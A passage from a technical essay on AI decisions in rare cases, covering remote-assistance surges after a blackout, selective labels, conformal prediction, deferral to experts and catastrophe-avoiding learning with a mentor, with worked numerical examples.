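With 829 cars and a 1% chance of a request from each, the average is about 8 requests. The standard deviation is about 3 if the cars are independent, but about 26 if the correlation between them, ρ, is only 0.1. The factor on the right is the divisor in the earlier formula for grouped cases. Records of past demand won't show this problem unless they include an event that affected the whole fleet.

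Unprecedented events can also reduce the number of people available and slow them down. The blackout cut the power at Waymo's facilities. Remote staff may take longer with each car when the streets are disorderly and the situation is new to them as well. If the time per request doubles, capacity in the example drops from 20 requests a minute to 10, and the queue grows twice as fast.

Hospitals can face a slower version of the same problem. Suppose a laboratory processes 1,000 slides a day, its novelty detector flags 5% of them, and its pathologists can review 100 flagged slides a day. A new scanner then changes how ordinary slides look, and the detector flags 30%. The backlog grows by 200 slides a day, reaching 1,000 after five working days. Ultra-rare diseases don't cause such surges on their own, because their patients arrive one at a time, but there is a permanent shortage of specialists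 who know them.

### Planning for a surge

After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It also built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

An alert of this kind can be fast and reliable because it pools evidence from the whole fleet. A single car at a dark junction can't distinguish a broken traffic light from a city-wide failure. If requests normally arrive at 10 a minute, an alarm set at more than 20 would go off by mistake about every ten hours. Requiring two minutes in a row above 20 would reduce that to about once in nine months. A jump to 30 requests a minute would usually trigger even the stricter alarm within two or three minutes. If managers then stopped the surge after ten minutes instead of 55, the queue would reach 100 requests instead of 550.

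Marking a region goes further, since one person's decision replaces hundreds of similar requests. Waymo might also have been able to do this hours before the surge, because it had detected the first dark lights at noon. But a wrong decision affects every car in the region. If the marker makes cars more willing to proceed, somebody has to be sure that this is right at every junction it covers, including those where the lights still work in one direction. Waymo gave the regulator no test results for either change.

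Extra staff are the more obvious remedy. The number of people at work at any moment must be at least

requests per minute × minutes needed for each.

If each request takes half a minute, five people can handle 10 a minute and 15 can handle 30. If confusion on the streets doubles the time to a full minute, handling 30 a minute takes 30 people. Paying 30 people to do the work of five on ordinary days would be expensive, so a company might keep a reserve on call. In the first example, ten people answer 20 requests a minute. If ten more start work 20 minutes into the surge, the queue peaks at 200 and clears 20 minutes later. The reserve should be somewhere the same power cut won't affect.

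When a queue can't be avoided, the team can reduce the damage by first answering cars that block a junction or an ambulance, and leaving those already at the kerb until last, though this doesn't shorten the average wait. Removing unnecessary requests also helps, because each one delays every car behind it. If 550 cars are waiting and the team answers 20 requests a minute, each request takes three seconds, so one needless request at the front of the queue adds a total of about 27.5 minutes of waiting across the fleet.

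The deferral rules described earlier don't account for this, because they apply a fixed penalty for asking. In the earlier table, a model with a 75% chance of being right should defer to an expert with a 95% chance when the penalty is 10 percentage points. If a long queue raises the penalty to 25 points, the model should answer by itself. A system could raise the penalty automatically as the queue grows, which would keep people free for the cases where they help most. But it would also make the machines act alone more often during an unprecedented event, when their estimates of their own accuracy are least reliable. A company using such a rule needs to decide beforehand how far the penalty may rise, and what a car should do when its own answer is unreliable and there is no time to wait for a person.

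## Learning and checking when outcomes are rarely observed

A system can't estimate how often it is right unless it learns how its decisions turned out. In rare cases it often doesn't learn this, and the remedy depends on why.

Some outcomes become known late, such as Kyra's diagnosis, which came almost 19 years after her first symptoms. Others are never known. When doctors withdraw life support, for example, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. Still others can be observed only after a particular decision, as when a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge grants bail. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues developed the idea in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*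 (2025), D'Amour explains that the central difficulty is that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

In medicine, a closely related problem has an older name, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper. If only patients with suspicious results get the definitive test, estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be very inaccurate.

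It also matters whether the hidden outcome exists, a distinction *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes. A mutation is present whether or not anyone tests for it, so a later test can reveal it. But nobody can find out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, because the loan was never made.

### The 950 patients nobody tested

Suppose a system reviews 1,000 patients and flags 50 for genetic testing. The tests confirm 10 cases, so 20% of the flags were right. The other 950 patients were not tested, so the system may have found every patient with the disease or, if all 950 have it, about 1% of them.

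The hospital now tests 100 of the 950 at random and finds no case. By the zero-error bound, up to 3% of the 950, or about 28 patients, could still have the disease, and the system would then have found only 10 of 38 cases. An exact calculation, which accounts for the group having only 950 people, lowers the limit to 26 missed patients. If the hospital tested 300 and found none, the exact limit would be 7 missed patients.

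Retraining on the tested patients can make such mistakes permanent. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem in an AI system where one part decides which proposed actions to carry out. If that part wrongly scores an action as worthless, the action never runs and nothing corrects the score. Similarly, if a diagnostic system has learned to wrongly dismiss some pattern of symptoms, patients with that pattern go untested and nothing corrects the mistake. The paper proposes giving every action at least a small chance of running.

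*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are available for a quarter of cases, half of them good and half bad. A program that always predicts a good outcome and one that always predicts a bad outcome look equally accurate on these cases. If all the hidden outcomes are good, the first program is right 87.5% of the time overall and the second 12.5%. If they are all bad, these figures are reversed. Even a billion more records with outcomes missing in the same way couldn't show which program is better.

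Mansouri assumes a limit on how much hidden outcomes differ from visible ones, and reports a range. The limit, Γ, is the largest factor by which the odds can differ between hidden and visible cases with the same recorded features. If Γ is 2 and half of the visible borrowers in such a group default, between a third and two-thirds of the hidden ones do.

To test this, Mansouri took loans with known outcomes and hid about 55% of the outcomes in a way that depended on what they were. Mansouri then compared three models by their average loss on the worst 5% or 10% of cases. Treating hidden outcomes like visible ones put 16 of 120 pairs of models in the wrong order. With Γ set to 3, the ranges for the worst 5% ranked 37 of 60 pairs, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. But Mansouri had also used a Γ of 3 to hide the outcomes, and a bank or a hospital wouldn't know the right value.

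### Giving some old cases more weight

Weighted conformal prediction deals with distribution shift by giving each calibration case *x* the weight

*w*(*x*) = (frequency of cases like *x* now) / (their frequency among the calibration cases)

and choosing the threshold from the weighted scores. According to Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, this works only if the ratio is known or very accurately estimated, and if the relation between a case's features and its answer has stayed the same.

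The ratio is hardest to estimate for rare cases. Suppose 2 of 1,000 calibration patients have an unusual pattern of symptoms, and 5% of patients at a new clinic have it. The estimated weight is 5% / 0.2% = 25. But with only two such patients in the calibration data, the pattern's true frequency in the calibration population could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%, so the right weight could be from about 7 to about 200. For a pattern that half the calibration patients have, the estimate would be within about 6% of the truth.

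The method also assigns the new patient's own weight to an infinite score, as a precaution. A weight of 200 is about 13% of the total, which exceeds the 10% error allowance, so a 90% set for this patient would have to list every disease.

Weighting each known outcome by one divided by its chance of becoming known can also correct for selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for this. First, among people with the same records, whether an outcome becomes known must be unrelated to what the outcome is. A judge who also responds to something outside the records can break this condition. Second, every person's outcome must have had some chance of becoming known.

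The 950 patients had no such chance, so there was nothing to weight. The same happened at the lender LendingClub, whose 2012 data Mansouri studied. Of 390,644 applicants, 180,903 had recorded credit scores below 660, and none of them received a loan. Mansouri had to extrapolate from approved borrowers to estimate results for all applicants, and the model that looked best on issued loans looked worst on those estimates. Random testing avoids the need to extrapolate. If the hospital tests 100 of the 950 patients at random, each case it finds represents an estimated 9.5 cases in the whole group.

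### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method that doesn't need to know how the cases have changed. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the error allowance after every outcome:

α_{*t*+1} = α_*t* + γ(α − err_*t*).

Here α is the target error rate, α_*t* is the allowance for case *t*, γ is the step size, and err_*t* is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the allowance by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine hits, so the allowance stays level only if one set in ten misses.

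Whatever the data, the share of misses after *T* cases is within

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ*T*)

of the target. With these settings and a starting allowance of 0.1, that is 181/*T*. It takes 18,100 outcomes to guarantee coverage within one percentage point of 90%, and for the 27 patients in the ROSAH cohort the formula guarantees nothing. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one, because it holds only on average over the whole stream of cases. It worked well on share prices, where the outcome arrives every day. A fixed threshold failed to cover the swings in Fannie Mae's shares during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one kept coverage near 90%.

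When err_*t* is unknown, there is no good value to put in the formula. If the software counts unknown outcomes as hits, the allowance climbs from 10% to 100% in 1,800 cases, and the sets end up empty. If it counts them as misses, the allowance falls below zero after 23 cases, and the sets contain every possible answer. Skipping the update freezes the threshold. If the software updates only on the outcomes that arrive, it aims for 90% coverage among diagnosed patients, who are probably the easier cases.

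Late outcomes do less damage. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of τ cases splits the method into τ separate sequences. If τ is 5, the method uses the outcome of case 1 to correct itself for case 6, the outcome of case 2 for case 7, and so on. A clinic that sees one such patient a week and waits a year for each diagnosis would have 52 sequences, each with one correction a year. Applying the guarantee to each sequence makes the overall margin 52 times as wide.

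*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that delay can also make the method overshoot, because several more predictions go out before the effect of a correction is visible. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that its own guarantee holds when labels arrive late, but only if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. In rare disease the two are related, because doctors tend to recognise the obvious cases first.

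Other methods manage with less. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers the situation in which the true answer comes out only if the prediction set contains it, as when doctors test for nothing else. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, go further and assume that nobody ever checks a prediction the system has issued. For each case, the system either gives a prediction set or asks for the true answer. It asks at random, for an expected *T*^(−1/3) of *T* cases. Average coverage then falls short of the chosen level by at most

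(2√(ln *m*) + 1) / *T*^(1/3),

where *m* is the number of thresholds it can choose from. With six thresholds and 1,000 cases, the system would ask about 100 times and the shortfall could be 37 points, so a setting of 90% guarantees only 53%. With a million cases the shortfall is at most 3.7 points, in return for 10,000 questions.

In practice the method performed better than its guarantee. Skalse and colleagues used it to sort thousands of chatbot prompts into 14 safety categories, obtaining the true category for about 5% of them. Adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, gave only modestly smaller prediction sets at the same coverage.

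### Learning whom to trust from one answer at a time

The deferral methods described earlier learn from cases in which the team knows both the right diagnosis and the expert's answer. Once a system is in use, the team has less information, because when the system answers by itself, they may find out whether it was right but not whether the expert would have been.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this situation. The method usually chooses the option with the highest score, but at case *t*, with probability *t*^(−1/3) (capped at one half), it picks at random from every possible diagnosis and every available expert. It then divides the feedback by the probability of that choice, to make up for some options being tried less often. About 150 of the first 1,000 decisions are made at random.

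Dang and colleagues prove a limit on the method's regret, which is its extra cost from errors and fees compared with the best fixed rule. The limit grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3), so the regret per case shrinks only as *T*^(−1/3). Cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many cases. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Feedback on the chosen option arrives after every case.
- The scores are linear functions of the case's features.
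- One linear rule does as well, by the training loss, as a linear rule picked afresh for each case.
- The system's choices don't influence which cases come next.

A clinic for ultra-rare diseases would fail the first condition. The random draw is a worse problem, because with 100 possible diseases and three experts, 97% of the random choices would be arbitrary diagnoses. A hospital could randomise only between reasonable options, for instance by sending a specialist some of the patients the system would have diagnosed alone, but the published limit doesn't cover this. Dang and colleagues' main real-world test used 100,000 news articles on four topics, with three simulated experts.

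The system by Montreuil and colleagues that corrects experts' predictable errors also needs an outcome after every case, and it assumes that asking an expert doesn't change that outcome. This holds for weather forecasters, but a medical specialist who is consulted may start a treatment that changes the outcome.

### Substitutes for a true outcome

Later records are the easiest place to look for outcomes, and they already contained seven of the 18 diagnoses in the study of 376 unsolved cases. But record review finds more outcomes for patients who stay in contact with doctors, and it repeats old mistakes, such as the wrong diagnosis of retinitis pigmentosa recorded for Brendon Paradis's father.

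When no record of an outcome can exist, experts can estimate what would have happened. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, had 38 specialists spend 1,032 hours assessing 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Three to five specialists estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. They all put the chance below 1% for 36% of patients, and at 1% or more for 16%. For the other 48%, they disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

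The specialists gave consistent judgements when they unknowingly reviewed 34 cases again, and they recognised 30 patients who had recovered. This is weak evidence about the doubtful cases, because nobody can ever check those. The panel also knew that these patients had died, and its members had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment from patients who look hopeless, whose deaths then seem to prove the doctors right.

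Training on such estimates changes a model greatly. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used the same hospital's registry, in which 1,429 of 2,497 patients had no usable outcome. A network trained only on known outcomes and one trained to match the experts ranked the known patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 88.2% and 88.4%. For the other patients, the first network's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by 41 points on average, and the second's by 5. But matching the experts raised the average squared error on known patients from 0.116 to 0.407, which is worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every patient a 50% chance. So the usual test on known cases can miss a large disagreement about the rest, and training a model to agree with experts can make its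 probabilities much less accurate where they can be checked.

Another AI model can judge thousands of cases cheaply, but a judge that agrees with people 88% of the time, like the one in AbstentionBench, is too inaccurate to measure rare failures. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and the judge mislabels 12% of both correct and incorrect decisions, the measured error rate will be 13.5%. A judge that learned from the same few published cases as the system is also likely to approve the same mistakes.

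Simulated cases have known answers, but they depend on their makers' assumptions, and a wrong assumption can ruin coverage, as it did for the admiral butterflies.

Prediction-powered inference uses a few true outcomes to correct many predicted ones. Its estimate of an average is

(average prediction over all *N* cases) + (average of true outcome minus prediction over the *n* checked cases).

Suppose half of all patients respond to a treatment, and a model predicts the response correctly 95% of the time and errs equally often in both directions. With 100 true outcomes alone, the standard error of the response rate is 5 percentage points. Adding predictions for 10,000 other patients cuts it to about 2.3 points, the same as having about 480 true outcomes. Chen and Li's synthetic labels, described earlier, rely on the same kind of correction.

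The method helps much less with rare events. Suppose a model predicts that none of the 950 untested patients has the disease, and testing 100 of them at random finds no case. The correction and its standard error are both zero, yet as many as 28 patients may still have the disease. The predictions for the other 850 don't lower that limit. The checked cases must also be a random sample, or be weighted to match one, because otherwise the correction carries their bias over to everyone else.

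### Where to spend a small budget

Mansouri also worked out which hidden outcomes are most worth recovering. The value of a case is

(how uncertain its outcome is) × (how much the outcome changes the large losses) / (cost of finding out).

In the test on loans, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest possible estimates by a median of 61%. Choosing the same number at random narrowed it by 16%. These figures depend on the assumed Γ.

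The rule often conflicts with the common advice to check the cases a model is least sure about. If a model gives a patient a 50% chance of disease, its squared error is 0.25 whatever the test result. If it gives 2%, the squared error is 0.0004 when the test is negative and 0.96 when it is positive. A confident "no" can therefore be the better case to check, provided there is real doubt about it.

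Targeting has a drawback. Suppose that in the 1,000-patient example the system missed 19 patients, with 15 among the 150 unflagged patients who had the highest scores and 4 among the other 800.

| How the hospital uses 100 tests | Missed patients found, on average | Possible cases among the 800 if tests there find none |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all 950 | 2 | 28 |
| 50 at random in each group | 5 | 47 |
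| All among the 150 with high scores | 10 | 800 |

A hospital that mainly wants to find and treat patients should use most of its tests on those with high scores. If it wants to know whether the system can safely dismiss people without a doctor's review, it needs to test a random sample of those the system would dismiss. Splitting the tests serves both aims, as long as the hospital records each patient's chance of selection. With 50 tests in each group, each case found among the 150 counts as three cases, and each case found among the 800 counts as 16.

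Before paying for any test, the hospital should collect the diagnoses already in other institutions' files. It should then reserve a fixed share of the tests for randomly chosen patients with low scores, and keep doing so even if the tests repeatedly find nothing. Nobody would otherwise check these patients again, and each negative result lowers the number of cases the system could be missing.

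## Choosing between acting, deferring and refusing

Random testing narrows the range of values a probability could have, but for rare cases the range often stays wide, and a doctor still has to decide what to do for the next patient. Suppose a patient's chance of having a disease is somewhere between 2% and 20%, but nobody knows where in that range. Each decision has a loss, which combines harm and money. The loss is 10 for treating a healthy patient, 100 for leaving a sick patient untreated, and zero for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one alone. The system can also pass the case to a specialist, for a loss of 4. Assume for now that the specialist is always right.

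If the chance of disease is *p*, the expected losses are

- treating: 10(1 − *p*)
- not treating: 100*p*
- specialist review: 4

Chow's cost rule would determine the best choice if *p* were known. Not treating is best below 4%, and specialist review is best from 4% to 60%. If no specialist is available, treating becomes better than not treating at 10/110, or 9.1%. The range from 2% to 20% includes both thresholds, so it doesn't determine the best choice with or without a specialist.

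### Three rules for an unknown probability

The most familiar rule is to make a best guess at *p* and choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Expected loss changes linearly with *p*, so only the average of the plausible values matters. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) shows this for a similar choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment. When *p* is 11%, the middle of the range, the expected loss is 4 for review, 8.9 for treating and 11 for not treating.

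A more cautious rule picks the option with the lowest maximum expected loss across the range. Economists call this rule maximin because they usually count welfare instead of losses.

The remaining rule compares worst-case regret. An option's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best option at the true *p*. If *p* is 2%, not treating is best, with a loss of 2, so treating has a regret of 9.8 − 2 = 7.8.

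| Option | Loss if *p* is 2% | Loss if *p* is 20% | Worst-case loss | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 9.8 | 8 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| Don't treat | 2 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Perfect review | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

With a perfect specialist, all three rules choose review, unless the best guess is below 4%. Now suppose the specialist is wrong in 20% of cases, whether or not the patient is sick. The loss from review becomes

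4 + 0.2 × [100*p* + 10(1 − *p*)] = 6 + 18*p*,

which reaches 9.6 when *p* is 20%. That is almost level with treating everyone, at 9.8. If the specialist gets a little worse, the rules disagree:

| Specialist's error rate | Worst-case loss of review (treating: 9.8) | Worst-case regret of review (treating: 7.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 11 | 5 |
| 45% | 16.6 | 8.6 |

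The worst-case loss rule stops favoring review by the specialist at an error rate of about 21%, and the regret rule does so at about 42%. The kind of error matters too. A specialist who never misjudges healthy patients but misses half of the sick ones would be wrong about only 10% of patients when *p* is 20%, yet the loss from review would be 14. With an ultra-rare disease, a specialist is more likely to miss sick patients than to misjudge healthy ones.

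### Arguments over the rules

Minimising expected loss gives the best total over many decisions if the guesses are right on average. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) accepts that this approach may be compelling when there is a credible prior. Rare cases often lack one. Suppose a specialist errs in 20% of cases. To minimise expected loss, a doctor who guesses a probability of 5% should not treat, one who guesses 11% should ask for a review, and one who guesses 17% should treat, even though all three guesses fit the evidence.

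The worst-case loss rule needs only the range, but it compares losses that can't occur together, because treating does worst at the lowest *p* and not treating does worst at the highest. Suppose the range were 0% to 11% and no specialist were available. The worst-case losses would be 10 for treating and 11 for not treating, so following the rule would mean treating everybody, even though it's possible that nobody has the disease. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats an older criticism that the rule is unreasonably pessimistic and can lead to pathological decisions.

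The regret rule gives a more sensible answer here. Treating has a regret of 10 if *p* is 0%, while not treating has a regret of only 2.1 if *p* is 11%, so the rule leaves patients untreated. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) argues for the rule on the grounds that a choice with small worst-case regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is.

But the regret rule depends heavily on the ends of the range, which are usually its least certain part. With only two options, the rule in Dominitz and Manski's example is to treat if the midpoint of the range is above the treatment threshold. The midpoint of 2% and 20% is 11%, which is above 9.1%, so the doctor should treat. Lowering the top of the range to 16% moves the midpoint to 9% and reverses the choice. The ranking of two options can also depend on whether a third is available. With a range of 2%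 to 16%, not treating has slightly less worst-case regret than treating (7.6 against 7.8), but adding the option of a perfect review raises the figure for not treating to 12 and reverses the ranking.

A health authority with many similar patients can also split them between the options. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains how to choose the shares that minimise worst-case regret. In the original example without a specialist, the authority would treat 61% of patients and leave the rest untreated, which lowers the worst-case regret from 7.8 to 4.7. Following up both groups would also help narrow the range. But a clinic that sees one such patient a year can't divide patients this way, and few patients would want a lottery to decide their care.

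### When the range itself may be wrong

Dominitz and Manski propose a way to make the ends of the range count for less. A team gives each possible value of *p* a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it, then multiplies the regret at that value by the weight. The weights aren't probabilities and needn't add up to 1. Suppose they fall steadily from 1 at *p* = 2% to 0.5 at *p* = 20%. Without a specialist, weighting lowers the worst regret of not treating from 12 to 6 and leaves that of treating at 7.8, so the doctor should not treat.

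The method also allows for a "none of the above" state, because it may be possible to bound the consequences of such a state without being able to list them. For example, the patient may have an undescribed disease, and treatment might leave such a patient up to 60 units worse off than no treatment, and never better off. If the rest of the range has full weight, not treating becomes the better choice once the undescribed disease's weight exceeds 0.2. At that weight, the regret from treating is 0.2 × 60 = 12 units, which equals the most regret that not treating can bring.

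This calculation quantifies the precautionary principle, the idea that decision-makers should favour options with fewer harmful surprises. It supports treatment if the undescribed disease might kill an untreated patient, so it doesn't always favour doing less. Dominitz and Manski admit that a decision-maker may struggle to choose the weight, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers find such weights useful.

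### When refusing is safe

In this example, refusing to act means not treating, which has the highest worst-case loss of any option. A system that withholds treatment whenever the evidence is weak is still making a decision, and sick patients bear the losses. Refusing is safe only if the default does little harm and somebody can maintain it until better information arrives.

For a patient with a slow disease, not treating can meet both conditions, as long as a doctor keeps monitoring the patient. It doesn't meet them for someone like Brendon Paradis, who was going blind without treatment. Waiting for a specialist has the same problem. If each week of waiting adds 2 to the loss from a perfect review, that loss reaches 10 after three weeks, which is more than the worst-case loss from treating at once.

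Stopping a self-driving car is nearly harmless at the kerb but dangerous in a fast lane. The risk also depends on how many other cars stop at the same time, since one stopped car is a nuisance but hundreds can block a city, as in the San Francisco blackout. A fleet operator therefore can't judge whether stopping is a safe default by testing one car at a time.

A forecaster who withholds a flood warning is in effect telling people they are safe, because people who hear nothing will probably assume so. The forecaster can also put off the decision only until the water arrives. Suppose an evacuation does 1 unit of harm and an unwarned flood does 200. If an evacuation would prevent all of the flood's harm, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 0.5%. A forecaster who waits until a flood is 50% likely is acting as if an unwarned flood were only twice as harmful as an evacuation.

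The best default is often a small, reversible step, such as ordering another test, pulling over before the next junction, or telling people to get ready to leave. Designers have to prepare these steps in advance, because a self-driving car can't work out a safe way to stop during its first blackout.

### Acting on a prediction set

Conformal prediction gives a doctor a list of possible diseases instead of a range for one probability. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) worked out who should use such a list, called a prediction set, in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. Prediction sets suit people who want a level of benefit they can count on in, say, 95% of cases, while calibrated probabilities suit those who want the best average result.

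To get this, they should work out the worst result each action could have if any answer in the set might be true, then take the action whose worst result is best. Kiyani and colleagues proved that when a decision-maker has only the set, no other rule offers a better guarantee against the least favourable data. They also proved that reducing full probabilities to a set loses nothing for this purpose if the method for building the set accounts for each action's benefits.

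They tested the approach on chest X-rays, using these benefits, which they drew up with the help of AI:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains "normal" and "pneumonia", the worst results of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4. The rule picks the action with the highest of these, which is ordering more tests. When the system instead chose the action with the best expected benefit, it took no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. The cautious rule cut that to under 10% and lowered the average benefit by less than 5%.

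The comparison probably makes caution look better than it should, because the classifier's probabilities seem to have been inaccurate for these patients. If COVID-19 is the only alternative to a normal X-ray, doing nothing has the highest expected benefit only when the probability of "normal" is above 57%. With more accurate probabilities, the expected-benefit rule would have missed fewer patients.

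In the table, every set with two or more conditions leads to more tests, so a set of all four is as useful as a set of two. That works here because testing is a fairly good response to all four conditions. Without the testing column, antibiotics and quarantine would tie for a set of all four, each with a guaranteed benefit of 2 out of 10, which is too low to be of much use.

Rare diseases make this worse when each disease has its own threshold, because any disease with too few calibration patients appears in every set. If one of these diseases is fatal without treatment, it will usually determine the worst case, and the rule may lead to every patient being tested or treated for it.

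The opposite problem is a harmful outcome that the set leaves out. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that the rule ignores such outcomes, however bad they are. They measure an action by its highest possible expected loss, given that the set misses the truth with probability at most α:

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside).

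The second term applies only when the worst loss outside the set is larger than the worst loss inside it. Suppose a 95% set for the patient in the treatment example contains only "healthy". Under the rule of Kiyani and colleagues, the patient would go untreated, since the worst loss from not treating is zero inside the set. With the added term, not treating scores 0.05 × 100 = 5, so a perfect review is better because it scores 4.

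Wang and Dobriban's method reduced critical mistakes in their tests, including one on medical diagnosis. Their theory assumes that each patient's prediction set has a 95% chance of containing the true diagnosis, but the sets they use in practice reach 95% only on average across patients. For a rare disease, the sets could therefore miss the true diagnosis far more than 5% of the time.

An average guarantee can also hide bad results for one action. A hospital's guarantee might hold for 95% of patients overall but fail for many of those it sends home. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) extends the approach so that the guarantee holds separately for each action. Borderline cases may then need larger prediction sets or fall back on the default action, which again has to be safe.

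### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

All these rules require someone to put numbers on the losses and probabilities. A system could instead learn by trying actions, but this is unacceptable if a single mistake can be fatal. If one untried action leads to lasting success and another to ruin, the system cannot tell from its own experience which is which.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a system that can ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises it. In each round the system sees a case, then either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the system never observes. The chance of getting through all the rounds safely is the product of these probabilities, and the system's regret is

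(the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout) − (the system's chance).

This standard is strict because the probabilities of surviving each round multiply. A system that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. A low average risk is therefore not enough, and the risk per round has to shrink as the number of rounds grows to keep the overall chance of survival from falling.

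In one method, the system keeps a set of candidate policies, at random times asks a mentor what to do, and gives more weight to the policies that agree with the answers. Before acting, it also measures how far the new case is from earlier ones in which the mentor recommended the same action. If the nearest of these is too far away, it asks the mentor.

Suppose there are *T* rounds and each case is described by *n* numbers. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the theorem says that

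- the expected regret shrinks at least as fast as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1))
- the share of rounds in which the system asks shrinks at least as fast as *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)).

With enough rounds, the system becomes nearly as safe as its mentor and asks it questions less and less often, but the number of rounds needed can be very large. When *n* is 1, halving the limit on regret takes 8 times as many rounds, and halving the limit on questions takes 64 times as many. When *n* is 10, halving the limit on regret takes about 2 million times as many rounds, and halving the limit on questions takes about 4 trillion times as many.

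The result also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. Without this condition, Plaut and colleagues proved that a system that asks for help in a share of cases that shrinks to zero can become almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible cases into many small groups, each with its own right action, so the system can't use an answer about one group to learn about another. There are more groups than questions, so the system has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but the combined risk grows with every wrong guess.

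*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to settings where an action changes later situations, as a treatment changes a patient's condition. The limits on the average shortfall per round and on the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks for help both shrink roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). With ten numbers per case (*n* = 10), halving either limit still takes about 4 million times as many rounds. The researchers describe these limits as "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

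### Do lessons carry over in the tail?

Both papers assume that advice about one case is nearly as good for a similar one. In symbols, using the mentor's action for case *x*′ on case *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

*L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

where *L* is a fixed number. The later paper gives the example of a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the description of the cases would have to place the two spots far apart.

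Rare diseases often break this assumption if the system works from symptoms alone. Given the ROSAH patient whose doctors first diagnosed multiple sclerosis, a system that had seen a mentor treat that disease would probably have found a close match and not asked for help. Genetic results would have distinguished the two diseases, but the system would not yet have had them. The method also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a case is, and the novelty detectors described earlier are far from perfect.

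If the system recognises that a case is unfamiliar, it asks for help, which is the safe choice in the theory. But then almost all of the reduction in questions comes from common cases. In a clinic that keeps seeing new diseases, the system will keep asking about them, because the cases are too different for the answers about one to help much with the next.

The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. If no specialist has seen the disease, matching the specialist's record offers little protection. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". Their model also assumes that the mentor answers immediately, so it doesn't account for waiting time.

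In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) removed the mentor, so their system can only follow a policy that works on familiar cases or do nothing. Acting can gain at most 1 per round, but its losses have no limit. Doing nothing always scores zero, and the system learns nothing from it. They proved that a cautious system can still learn if it starts near the familiar cases and acts only where it can limit the damage.

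Liaw and Plaut also proved that no method can guarantee this kind of learning when every case is extremely unfamiliar. The system could be in either of two worlds. In one, acting on these cases always gains 1. In the other, a single action causes a loss comparable to all the gains the system could ever have made. A system that never acts can't find out which world it is in, and one that acts to find out risks that loss. They conclude that the best policy in this situation is never to act.

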